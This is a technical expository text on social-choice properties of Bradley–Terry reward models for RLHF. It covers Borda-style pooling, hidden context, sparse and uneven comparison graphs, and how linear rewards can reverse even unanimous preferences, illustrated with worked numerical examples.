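A 71% win rate for $a$ against $c$ is far from unanimous, but it is enough to reverse the majority's preference for $b$ over $a$. Raising that rate from 99% to 99.99% doubles the log-odds, but it adds only 0.01 to the Borda score of $a$ and hardly changes the prediction. The order depends on the total number of votes each response wins. Response $a$ won 39 more votes against $c$ than $b$ did, and $b$ won 10 more than $a$ in their direct vote, so $a$ comes first with 29 more votes overall.

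Fitting the three scores to the log-odds by least squares gives almost the same threshold, 69%, but above it $a$'s lead over $b$ grows much faster than under maximum likelihood. At 99% the lead is 1.26 with least squares and 0.44 with maximum likelihood. At 99.99% it is 2.80 and 0.46. The choice of method also affects how much $b$ must improve to regain first place. If $a$ wins 99 votes against $c$, $b$ needs 90 votes against $c$ under maximum likelihood and 99 under least squares.

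Much of the reversal is due to the weak showing of $b$ against $c$, which is itself a fairly contested pair.

### Whether a wide win rate shows a strong preference

Ranking $a$ first goes against the majority's preference, but that alone does not make it wrong. Since the eighteenth century, when Borda and Condorcet proposed rival methods, voting theorists have argued about whether a majority should always prevail over a minority that cares more.

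The argument for $a$ starts from how far apart voters rank $a$ and $b$. With complete rankings, the Borda score counts places: a voter gives 2 points to the first response, 1 to the second and none to the last. Response $a$ collects 144 points and $b$ collects 115. Of the 55 people who prefer $b$ to $a$, 54 put $a$ directly behind $b$. Of the 45 who prefer $a$, 40 put $b$ last, with $c$ in between. In total, the minority ranks $a$ above $b$ by 85 places and the majority ranks $b$ above $a$ by 56. If a larger distance in a ranking is evidence of a stronger preference, the minority has the stronger case.

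Majority rule cannot take this into account, and 48 people could change their minds about $a$ and $c$ without changing the result. Under Borda, each of their votes adds 0.01 to a score. Maskin uses this difference to defend Borda in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. In his impossibility theorem, Kenneth Arrow required the order of two options to depend only on how voters rank those two. Maskin calls this condition unjustifiably stringent because it rules out sensitivity to the intensity of preferences. He replaces it with a weaker one, which also lets the order depend on how many other options each voter places between the two. The Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies this weaker condition along with several other axioms that nearly all voting rules satisfy.

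A more familiar precedent, from sport, is ranking by number of wins, which Hamilton and colleagues describe as a strong norm in tournaments where everyone plays everyone. They note that Rubinstein gave this method an axiomatic basis in 1980.

The weak point is using a response's place in a ranking to measure how strongly a voter prefers it. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, observe that the utilities implied by a rule like Borda's take "a particular arbitrary form" that depends only on rank, and that the rule assumes every voter shares them. A one-place difference counts the same whether a voter barely prefers the first response or finds the second useless. Siththaranjan and colleagues express this as an identity. Up to a constant factor, the Borda score replaces each person's rating of a response with the share of responses that person rates lower, then averages over people.

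Suppose we could ask the 100 voters to rate each response from 0 to 100. The two sets of ratings below, invented for illustration, both produce the original rankings.

| Voters | Ranking | First case: a, b, c | Second case: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | b, a, c | 85, 90, 20 | 40, 90, 38 |
| 5 | a, b, c | 90, 85, 20 | 60, 59, 58 |
| 40 | a, c, b | 85, 5, 20 | 60, 50, 58 |
| 1 | b, c, a | 5, 90, 20 | 58, 60, 59 |
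| Average | | 84, 56, 20 | 49, 72, 47 |

In the first case, $c$ is a poor answer and $b$ contains something 40 people find unacceptable. Nearly everyone is happy with $a$, and the Bradley–Terry order agrees with the average rating. In the second case, $c$ is a copy of $a$ with a typo. Almost everyone prefers $a$ to $c$, but only by a point or two, and most people would much rather have $b$. The 99% win rate reflects wide agreement about a trivial improvement, but it still requires the widest reward gap of the three pairs, and the model ranks $a$ first.

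The votes are identical in both cases, so no way of processing them can get both right. Majority rule fails in the first case and the Bradley–Terry fit fails in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method always orders responses by their average utility. The second case also illustrates their result that the Bradley–Terry fit can disagree with average utility even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair.

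Their central idea is hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the voter is. In their example, a chatbot advises students on paying for college. High-income students slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while low-income students care a great deal about seeing it. If 80% of users have high incomes, the answer without the grant could win 80% of the votes. With only two responses, Borda and majority rule pick the same winner, so both favour leaving the grant out. The high win rate reflects the size of the group with a mild preference, even though the losing group's preference is much stronger.

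Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that, when ratings are spread roughly normally, Borda gives very high and very low ratings less weight than an average would, which weakens the simple defence that the fit measures intensity of preference. They leave open whether the lower weight is bad. In the college example it hurts the students who need help, but a system that catered to whoever held the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

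They do give a condition under which the order of the fitted scores matches the order of average utility. Each person's departure from the average rating must be random, independent from one response to the next, and drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This reasonably describes voters who share a standard and apply it noisily, but it excludes disagreement about the standard itself. Under that condition, the win rate depends only on the difference in average utility and rises with it. If $b$ beats $a$ more than half the time, $b$ must have the higher average, so it must do at least as well as $a$ against $c$. In the 100-voter profile, $b$ beats $c$ only 60% of the time while $a$ beats $c$ 99% of the time, so those votes do not meet the condition.

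A small experiment in the same paper shows what happens when the spread does differ. Each response has a quality between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equals the quality. From 0.8 upward, half of the people get twice the quality and the other half get nothing, so the average utility still equals the quality. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average. A response of quality 0.9 beats nearly everything among the people who like it and almost nothing among the rest, so it has the same Borda score as a response of quality 0.4, which everyone values equally.

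Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained language-model reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested each model on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 52% for the one trained only on helpfulness. They attribute the combined model's result to Borda-style pooling. This experiment supports the theorem less strongly than the synthetic one, because a neural network cannot set each response's score independently and the dataset does not cover every pair equally.

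Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response and rank responses by a low quantile of that distribution. In one version, this cut the rate at which harmful answers were preferred from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The method recovers some information about disagreement that is lost in a single score, but it still cannot distinguish the two cases in the table, because the votes are the same in both.

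Nitzan and Nitzan try to compare the two errors. When majority rule overrides the Borda order, they measure the error as the lost Borda lead divided by the higher Borda score. When Borda overrides a majority, they measure it as the majority's margin divided by the majority's size. For $a$ and $b$, the error is 29/144 (20%) under majority rule and 10/55 (18%) under Borda. Borda's error is slightly smaller on this profile, although they conclude that majority rule is better on average over possible preferences. The comparison is not fully neutral, because it uses Borda scores to measure intensity, and whether they do measure it is the point in dispute.

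### The influence of the third response

Even someone who accepts positions in a ranking as a rough guide to strength of preference may object to the influence of $c$, which no voter ranks first. Without $c$, the data are 55 votes to 45 in favour of $b$ over $a$, and the fit puts $b$ ahead by 0.20. With $c$ included, the fit puts $a$ ahead by 0.44, although every voter's preference between $a$ and $b$ is the same.

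*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists Arrow's condition among the requirements a developer might consider when combining many people's feedback. To see how it is violated in this profile, suppose the 40 voters who rank $a$, $c$, $b$ had ranked $a$, $b$, $c$ instead. Response $b$ would then beat $c$ unanimously, and its Borda score would be 1.55, above $a$'s 1.44, although no voter had changed their order of $a$ and $b$.

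This gives voters a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If those 40 people really prefer $b$ to $c$, honest votes put $b$ first. But $a$ comes first if just 12 of them claim to prefer $c$ to $b$. They can still vote honestly between $a$ and $b$. The tactic would fail under majority rule here, because $b$ would still beat both $a$ and $c$.

The outcome also depends on which other responses are in the pool. If we add a fourth response $d$, which loses to $b$ by 99 to 1 and to $a$ by 60 to 40, the Borda score of $b$ becomes 2.14 and that of $a$ 2.04, so $b$ returns to first place. Teams in a football league face a fixed set of opponents and are expected to beat the weak ones, but in reward modelling the opponents are whatever responses the language model happened to write. A developer who samples more answers like $c$ will therefore favour $a$ without meaning to.

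With more responses, the fit can reverse larger majorities. Suppose every voter ranks $m$ responses and a majority share $p$ prefers $b$ to $a$. Each of these voters puts $b$ at least one place above $a$, while each of the others can put $a$ up to $m-1$ places above $b$. So $b$ can lose only if $(1-p)(m-1) > p$, which means $p < (m-1)/m$. With three responses, the fit cannot reverse a majority of two thirds or more. Xiao and colleagues quote a 2022 paper on OpenAI's training data in which labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. If many people ranked the same nine, the fit could reverse a majority of up to 88%, but labelling is expensive and usually only one person judges each comparison.

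## Four responses compared unevenly: when log-odds decide the order

The 100 voters in the last example each ranked all three responses, so every pair received the same number of votes. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) notes that people more often supply separate pairwise comparisons than rankings. Some pairs may then get hundreds of votes while others get none. With uneven counts, the fitted scores need not follow the Borda order, and log-odds can decide which response comes first.

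Suppose 100 people vote on each of three pairs among four responses, and nobody compares the remaining pairs.

| Pair | Win rate | Reward gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| a over c | 99% | 4.595 |
| b over d | 90% | 2.197 |
| d over c | 90% | 2.197 |

If people did compare $a$ with $b$, 55% of them would choose $b$.

The three comparisons link the responses in a chain, from $a$ to $c$ to $d$ to $b$. The chain has no closed loop, so one set of scores matches all three win rates. With the score of $c$ at zero, $d$ gets 2.197, $b$ gets 4.394 and $a$ gets 4.595. Response $a$ leads $b$ by 0.201, and the model predicts that $a$ would win 55% of the votes between them, the exact reverse of what people would choose. (Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, and 99/(9 × 9) = 11/9 = 55/45.)

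Every residual is zero, so a developer who checked the model against its training votes would find a perfect fit. The check would miss intransitivity, which *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) defines for each pair as the distance, in log-odds, between its true win rate and its Bradley–Terry win rate. For $a$ and $b$, this distance is 0.40.

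Equal voting would have put $b$ first. If the two other missing pairs matched the chain's predictions, with $a$ beating $d$ 91.7% of the time and $b$ beating $c$ 98.8%, the Borda score of $b$ would be 2.44 and that of $a$ 2.36.

### What an indirect comparison assumes

Hamilton and colleagues credit I. J. Good with showing in 1955 that the Bradley–Terry model follows from the requirement that odds multiply along a chain. How the model ranks $a$ and $b$ depends entirely on that requirement.

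Hamilton and colleagues also describe a 1983 argument by Thomas Jech for comparing two teams that have never met. If $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, that counts as a win for $i$ over $k$. If both results go the other way, $k$ wins, and otherwise judgment is reserved. Extended to the chain here, $a$ beats $b$ when $a$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $d$ and $d$ beats $b$, which has probability 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099. The reverse has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0081. The ratio is again 55 to 45, but judgment is reserved 98.2% of the time. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold".

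The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution, ranks $b$ above $a$, reversing the Bradley–Terry order. Under this model, a 99% win rate needs a gap of 2.326 and a 90% win rate needs 1.282. Two gaps of 1.282 add up to 2.563, which puts $b$ ahead of $a$ by 0.237 and predicts that $b$ wins 59% of the votes against $a$. The order changes because the logistic function has heavier tails. For $a$ to lead, the gap at 99% must be more than twice the gap at 90%. It is 2.09 times as large for the logistic function and 1.82 times for the normal curve. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits. Here they agree perfectly on the three observed pairs, so the votes on those pairs cannot show which curve is right.

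### One more dissent

The order of $a$ and $b$ also depends on a single vote. If one more person had chosen $c$ over $a$, $a$'s win rate would have been 98% and its gap over $c$ 3.89. That is less than $b$'s gap of 4.39, so $b$ would have ranked above $a$.

| Votes for a over c, of 100 | Gap between a and c | Lead of a over b | Predicted win rate of a over b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no finite gap | no finite lead | approaches 100% |
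| 99 | 4.60 | 0.20 | 55.0% |
| 98 | 3.89 | −0.50 | 37.7% |
| 97 | 3.48 | −0.92 | 28.5% |

The other two pairs are a little less sensitive. One extra vote for $b$ over $d$ leaves $a$ narrowly ahead, and a second puts $b$ in front.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models, an additional vote for one response over another never lowers the winner's score relative to any other response's and never raises the loser's. A dissenting vote against $a$ therefore never lowers $b$'s score relative to $a$'s, even though $b$ was not part of that comparison.

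The table shows why lopsided win rates give unreliable gaps. With $n$ votes, the standard error of a win rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A small change in the win rate changes the log-odds by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much, so the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 100 votes, the standard error of the win rate is 1.0 percentage point at 99% and 5.0 at 55%. Converting to log-odds multiplies these errors by about 101 and 4, which makes the 99% estimate the less precise one, with the standard errors mentioned earlier of about 1.0 at 99% and 0.2 at 55%.

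The standard error of 1.0 is only a rough guide, because the errors at 99% are far from symmetric. If the true win rate is 99%, there is a 37% chance that 100 voters all choose $a$. In that case, no finite score for $a$ maximises the likelihood. In the remaining samples, the estimated gap averages 4.24, below the true 4.60. If the win rates in the first table are the true ones and the same poll runs many times, $a$ comes first in about 61% of the runs, and in well over half of those it won every vote.

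Theorists often avoid infinite estimates by confining all scores to a fixed range, but this introduces bias. In *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) simulated 25 items with true scores spaced evenly from −1 to 1 and compared each pair five times. When they confined the fitted scores to that same range, the fit systematically underestimated the best items and overestimated the worst. Widening the range to between −2 and 2 removed much of the bias. In the four-response chain, a tight limit would shrink the gap that decides the order of $a$ and $b$.

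### A few direct votes

Now suppose some people also compare $a$ and $b$ directly, and 55% choose $b$. This closes the chain into a loop, and the log-odds around the loop don't sum to zero. No set of scores can match all four observed log-odds, so the fit spreads the error over all four pairs.

Let each original pair have $n$ votes and the new pair $m$. When $a$ and $b$ tie, the model predicts 50% on the new pair, which leaves a residual of 0.05 and a pull of $0.05m$ in favour of $b$. The other pairs must balance it. The predicted win rate of $a$ over $c$ falls to $0.99 - 0.05m/n$, and the two 90% predictions rise to $0.90 + 0.05m/n$. The scores of $a$ and $b$ are equal when

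$$\ln\frac{0.99-0.05m/n}{0.01+0.05m/n} = 2\ln\frac{0.90+0.05m/n}{0.10-0.05m/n}$$

which gives $m/n = 0.035$. If each of the three original pairs has 1,000 votes, 35 direct votes are enough to put $b$ ahead. The predicted win rate on the 99% pair falls only to 98.8%, and the two 90% predictions rise to 90.2%.

Direct votes have so much influence because the chain measures the gap between $a$ and $b$ very poorly. The squared standard errors of the three gaps add up:

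$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{0.0099}+\frac{1}{0.09}+\frac{1}{0.09}\right) = \frac{101.0+11.1+11.1}{n} = \frac{123.2}{n}$$

The 99% pair accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Direct votes have a squared standard error of only $4.04/m$, so one direct vote provides as much information about this gap as 30 votes on each of the three pairs. The estimated lead of $a$ is +0.20 from the chain and −0.20 from the direct votes. The precision-weighted average of these estimates is zero when they are equally precise, which happens at $m/n = 0.033$, close to the exact answer.

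Resistances in series add in the same way, and statisticians use the analogy formally. They treat each response as a junction in an electrical network and each compared pair as a wire that conducts better the more comparisons it has. The effective resistance between two junctions is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the network between them. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) bounds the main part of an estimated gap's squared error by a multiple of this resistance.

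In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove a two-term bound on the error of the maximum-likelihood fit. The first term grows with the resistance between the two items, and the second shrinks as the whole network becomes better connected. When the first term is sufficiently larger than the second, the error is approximately normal, and its variance is the effective resistance of a network whose wire resistances also depend on the true scores. In the four-response chain, a wire's resistance is inversely proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a 99% wire has about nine times the resistance of a 90% wire with the same number of votes.

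These results assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true, in which case uneven voting is fairly harmless. In a random design where every pair has some minimum chance of being compared, Han and colleagues require only that this minimum be large enough, and the other pairs can receive any number of votes. Adding votes to a pair never increases the resistance between any two items.

When no scores match all the win rates, extra votes also change the scores that the fit converges to, because the loss weights each pair by how often people compare it. With only the three original pairs, about 12,000 votes on each would put $a$'s lead two standard errors above zero. The developer would then be fairly confident in an order that most people reject, whereas about 400 direct votes would give the same confidence in the right order.

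### Why reward-model comparisons are sparse and uneven

Comparisons are sparse because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. A hundred responses to one prompt make 4,950 pairs, and 100 votes on each would take 495,000 votes. If each pair has the same small chance of being compared, a network of $N$ responses usually stays disconnected until responses average about $\ln N$ comparisons each, or roughly seven for 1,000 responses. In reward modelling, most responses take part in only one comparison.

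A developer with a large budget might still compare answers unevenly, for example by comparing every new answer only with one reference answer. This requires few pairings and keeps all the answers connected, but the order of any two new answers then depends entirely on how each does against the reference. If the reference is poor, like $c$, nearly everyone prefers both new answers, and their order depends on a small difference between lopsided win rates. For example, $a$ leads $b$ because it wins 99.0% of its comparisons with $c$, while $b$ wins 98.8%.

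Theoretical work usually assumes that every pair of items is equally likely to be compared. Han and colleagues observe that this assumption fits poorly when the items fall into communities. Reward data are an extreme case, because people normally compare two responses to the same prompt, and only shared features connect one prompt to another.

With a linear reward, a chain of comparisons can therefore run across prompts. Suppose three comparisons on three unrelated prompts have win rates of 99%, 90% and 90%, and their feature differences are $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$, none of which is a linear combination of the other two. Suppose also that nobody has voted on $a$ or $b$, two responses to a fourth prompt whose feature difference is exactly $D_1 - D_2 - D_3$. A model trained only on the three comparisons gives $a$ a reward 0.20 higher than $b$'s.

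Pukdee and colleagues use a measure they call connectivity to assess how well a dataset ties its scores together, for tabular rewards, linear rewards and neural networks. For a linear reward it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so it is low when the comparisons reveal little about some direction in feature space. In their synthetic tests, connectivity fell when the losing responses were mostly very bad or mostly very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

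They also trained linear rewards on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested all the rewards on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

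SHP, the best-connected dataset, did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins. UltraFeedback did best, but it had an advantage because the test came from its own collection. The two safety datasets differed almost fourfold in connectivity but had similar accuracy. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of similar subject matter, and the test labels came from another reward model.

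### How the majority loses and when unanimity survives

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a tabular fit can violate pairwise majority consistency under any model whose curve from score gaps to win rates is strictly increasing, differentiable and strictly log-concave, meaning that its logarithm bends downward everywhere. Their construction uses three new responses, $x$, $y$ and $z$, where $x$ ties 5 to 5 with each of the others and $y$ beats $z$ by 100 to 1. The ties are symmetric, so the best fit puts $x$ exactly halfway between $y$ and $z$. The 100-to-1 vote puts $y$ on top, and the Bradley–Terry scores are 3.12 for $y$, 1.56 for $x$ and 0 for $z$.

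If $x$ gets a small number $\varepsilon$ of extra votes in each of its two comparisons, the majorities form the order $x$, $y$, $z$, so the axiom requires $x$ to come first. But the fitted scores change continuously with the votes, and $y$ had a clear lead, so $y$ stays first when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In the Bradley–Terry case, $y$ stays first even with a whole extra vote in each comparison, where $x$ beats each of the others by 6 to 5.

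They also give a smaller example, in which $x$ beats both $y$ and $z$ by 3 to 2, and $y$ beats $z$ by 10 to 1. The fit scores $y$ 0.32 higher than $x$. If $y$ had beaten $z$ by only 4 to 1, $x$ and $y$ would have tied.

The reversal does not require unequal vote counts across pairs, although the published examples depend strongly on them, as Ge and colleagues write. If every pair gets the same number of votes and the win rates stay the same, the Borda score of $y$ in the smaller example is 0.40 + 0.91 = 1.31, against 1.20 for $x$, so $y$ still comes first.

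The paper's estimate of how often this happens also matches what equal counts would give. Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majorities at random, each uniformly between 50% and 100%, and found violations in 16.6% of cases for Bradley–Terry and 17.8% for Thurstone–Mosteller. Under the Borda order, $y$ overtakes $x$ when $y$'s margin over $z$ exceeds $x$'s margin over $z$ plus twice $x$'s margin over $y$. This happens in one-twelfth of cases, and the last response overtakes the middle one in another twelfth, for a total of one-sixth, or about 16.7%.

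Unequal vote counts alone can change which response the fit ranks first. In the four-response chain, if the three missing pairs have the win rates discussed earlier, the majorities rank $b$ first, then $a$, $d$ and $c$. The fit returns that order when all six pairs have the same number of votes. If the three missing pairs have only one-hundredth as many votes as the others, the fit ranks $a$ first, even though the win rates are the same.

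Pooling data can have a similar effect. In another example from Noothigattu and colleagues, $x$ beats $z$ by 6 to 4 in each of two datasets. In one of them $z$ also beats $y$ by 100 to 1, and in the other $y$ beats $x$ by 100 to 1. Each dataset forms a chain, and each fit puts $x$ above $z$. When the data are pooled, the two lopsided comparisons together lead the Bradley–Terry fit to put $z$ ahead of $x$ by 3.9 and predict that $z$ wins 98% of the votes between them, although $x$ won 12 of the 20 direct votes.

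Bringing $x$ level with $z$ would take 495 direct votes at 60%, almost five times as many as each lopsided pair has. In the four-response chain, the number of direct votes needed was only 3.5% of the count on each of the other pairs. The chain needs fewer because its 99% gap and two 90% gaps nearly cancel, whereas both lopsided comparisons here push in the same direction.

Noothigattu and colleagues call the fit's behaviour on the pooled data "perfectly sensible". If the lopsided votes come from people who share a standard, a few contested votes should not overturn the lopsided ones. The defence is weaker when the two lopsided votes come from different groups, because a strong preference in each group need not imply anything about how either group would vote on $x$ and $z$.

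Pareto optimality still holds for tabular rewards, but its definition must account for pairs being compared different numbers of times. Suppose $x$ beats $y$ by 100 to 0, $y$ beats $z$ in a single vote, and $z$ beats $x$ in another. All three comparisons are unanimous, yet no ranking can agree with all of them. The Bradley–Terry fit agrees with the 100 votes and contradicts both single votes. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore apply the axiom only when $x$ wins the direct vote against $y$ and also has more wins and fewer losses than $y$ against every third response.

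Under that condition, the best fit cannot score $y$ above $x$. If it did, swapping their scores would give a fit with higher likelihood. Against every third response, $x$ has more wins and fewer losses than $y$, so the swap gives the higher score to the response with the better record. The swap also makes the direct vote between them more probable. When every voter prefers $x$ to $y$ and votes on every pair, the condition holds except that some counts may be tied, and the same argument works.

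When pairs have different numbers of votes, a unanimous vote may not meet the theorem's condition. If the three original pairs in the four-response chain each have 1,000 votes, with win rates unchanged, and three people compare $a$ with $b$ directly and all choose $b$, the fit still puts $a$ first. A fourth such vote would put $b$ ahead. The theorem does not apply because $b$ has no recorded wins against $c$, while $a$ has 990.

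## Near-duplicate responses: a unanimous preference reversed

In the length example, a 99% preference was outweighed by a single contested pair once the feature difference behind the 99% preference shrank to a tenth of the usual size. With several features, a reward model can even reverse a preference that every voter shares. For example, everyone prefers a correct answer to a physics problem over a copy with one wrong digit in the last line, but the two answers have nearly identical features unless the embedding is unusually sensitive to that digit. The model can then score the wrong answer higher, and more votes in the same proportions will not correct it.

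### The six-response construction

Ge and colleagues proved this with two features and six responses. The first three responses are $a$ at (2, 1), $b$ at (1, 1) and $c$ at (0, 0). A majority of voters rank $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ last, and everyone else ranks them in reverse.

Suppose the majority is 60%. Every pair then has a win rate of 60% and needs a reward gap of 0.41. The three gaps can't all be 0.41, because the gap between $a$ and $c$ is the sum of the other two. The Bradley–Terry fit puts $b$ halfway, 0.27 above $c$ and 0.27 below $a$. It predicts 56.7% on the two short steps and 63.3% on the pair $a$–$c$, so all three residuals have size 0.033. These scores determine the weights:

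$$\theta_1 = r_a - r_b = 0.27, \qquad \theta_2 = 2r_b - r_a = 0$$

The model ignores the second feature.

Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response, shifted by a small distance $\varepsilon$. They put $a'$ at $(2-\varepsilon, 1)$, $b'$ at $(1-\varepsilon, 1)$ and $c'$ at $(-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$, where $\delta$ is a small enough positive number (one half is small enough here). The majority now ranks the six responses $a, a', b, b', c', c$ and the minority ranks them $c', c, b', b, a', a$. All voters prefer $c'$ to $c$, but the two groups disagree about every other pair.

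If $\varepsilon$ were zero, each copy would coincide with its original. Each of the three original comparisons would occur four times, and comparing a response with its copy would add a constant to the loss, so the best weights would still be (0.27, 0). The loss changes continuously with $\varepsilon$, so the weights stay close to these values when $\varepsilon$ is small. The score of $c'$ is then about $0.27\varepsilon$ lower than that of $c$, so the fit violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because some linear reward produces the majority's own ranking, which agrees with the majority on every pair.

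Nasipuri and colleagues report in a footnote that the published proof has an incorrect value of $\theta$, which can be corrected. They don't say which value, but it is probably the vector (1, 1), which the proof gives as the source of the majority's ranking. Under (1, 1), $c'$ would score $-\varepsilon/2$, below $c$, so the preference would not be unanimous. The vector (1, 3) repairs the example by giving the six responses scores of 5, $5-\varepsilon$, 4, $4-\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon/2$ and 0, in the intended order.

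This construction proves Theorem 3.1, which covers many losses besides Bradley–Terry. As before, $\ell(t)$ is the loss from one vote when the gap against the voter's choice is $t$. Suppose $\ell$ is never negative, falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere, and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. Then any rule that fits a linear reward by minimising $\ell$ fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The exponential and hinge losses also meet these conditions. Requiring $\ell$ to fall below $\ell(0)$ excludes losses such as $\max(0, t)$, which a model can minimise by setting every weight to zero.

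A method fails an axiom if some set of votes produces a violation, so the theorem doesn't show how common violations are. (In one set of real rankings, Nasipuri and colleagues found that a linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed about 2% of the unanimous pairs.) Uneven sampling can't explain the failure, because every voter ranks all six responses and every pair gets the same number of votes.

### Why the unanimous pair loses

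Hollender and Kraiczy show that copying only $c$ is enough to reverse the unanimous preference. The reversal needs this copy as a fourth response because a linear reward with two features can fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ as freely as a tabular reward. The example below uses their layout with rounder numbers, and its two features are helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
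|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | −6 |
| b | 1 | −3 |
| c′ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Sixty voters care only about helpfulness and rank the responses $a, b, c', c$. Forty care only about harmlessness and rank them $c', c, b, a$. The copy $c'$ is slightly better than $c$ on both qualities, so all 100 voters prefer it.

The Bradley–Terry fit gives helpfulness a weight of −0.015 and harmlessness a weight of −0.104. The reward therefore falls when either quality rises, even though no voter wants less of either. The fit gives $c$ a higher reward than $c'$.

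| Pair | Win rate | Predicted | Residual | Feature difference | Pull (100 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 55.2% | +0.048 | (7, −3) | (33.5, −14.3) |
| a over c | 60% | 62.4% | −0.024 | (8, −6) | (−19.4, 14.6) |
| a over c′ | 60% | 62.5% | −0.025 | (7.99, −6.01) | (−19.6, 14.8) |
| b over c | 60% | 57.4% | +0.026 | (1, −3) | (2.6, −7.8) |
| b over c′ | 60% | 57.4% | +0.026 | (0.99, −3.01) | (2.5, −7.7) |
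| c′ over c | 100% | 49.97% | +0.500 | (0.01, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The pulls add up to zero, apart from rounding. The unanimous pair's residual is about ten times the largest residual among the other pairs, but its pull is tiny because its feature difference is so small, so the five disputed pairs almost entirely determine the weights.

The negative weights come from the way the disputed pairs fit together. The best compromise among them puts $b$ about 0.30 and $a$ about 0.51 above $c$. Harmlessness alone nearly achieves this. With a weight of −0.104 it puts $b$ 0.31 and $a$ 0.63 above $c$, and a small negative weight on helpfulness then lowers $a$ much more than $b$. The model has reproduced the order that the helpfulness voters chose by rewarding harm. (By the net-vote rule, the weight on helpfulness starts out rising from zero, so it also changes sign during training.)

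The gap between $c$ and $c'$ is only 0.0012, and reversing it does little harm in itself. But the model uses the same weights to score responses that nobody has compared. A new response at (5, 5) would be far better than $c$ by both standards, yet the model would score it 0.60 below $c$ and predict that only 36% of voters would choose it over $c$.

A longer feature difference keeps the model from reversing the unanimous preference. The next table shows the results of refitting the model with $c'$ moved to $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$ for several values of $\varepsilon$.

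| $\varepsilon$ | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Predicted win rate of c′ over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.015 | −0.104 | 49.97% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.082 | 49.8% |
| 0.33 | 0.036 | −0.036 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | −0.010 | 50.6% |

The order becomes correct at $\varepsilon \approx 0.33$, when the difference between $c'$ and $c$ is about a twentieth as long as the difference between $a$ and $c$. Extra votes can also correct the order, but at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the unanimous pair would need about 3,000, compared with 100 for each of the other pairs.

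The reversal depends on these voters choosing differently from how the model assumes they do. A voter who ranks by helpfulness always picks the more helpful response, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 8. In a linear Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is linear in the feature difference, so the model predicts a near tie between any two responses with nearly identical features. If people were almost indifferent between near-duplicates, their votes would split and there would be no unanimous preference to reverse. The risk comes from small edits that matter a great deal to readers but barely change the embedding.

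### Disagreement as a limit on the weights

The model could fit the unanimous pair only with very large weights. For a feature difference of (0.01, 0.01), the weights must sum to 460 to produce a gap of 4.60. But weights of 230 each would score $a$ 460 higher than $c$, and each of the 40 votes for $c$ would add a loss of about 460.

Hollender and Kraiczy identify this as the general mechanism. When voters disagree on a pair, a wide gap in either direction raises the loss. On a 60% pair, the average loss per vote is 0.67 at the best gap and 2.01 at a gap of 5. If the disputed feature differences span the whole feature space, every large weight vector creates a wide gap on some disputed pair, so disagreement limits the size of the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget, most of which goes to directions that appear often in the data or have long feature differences.

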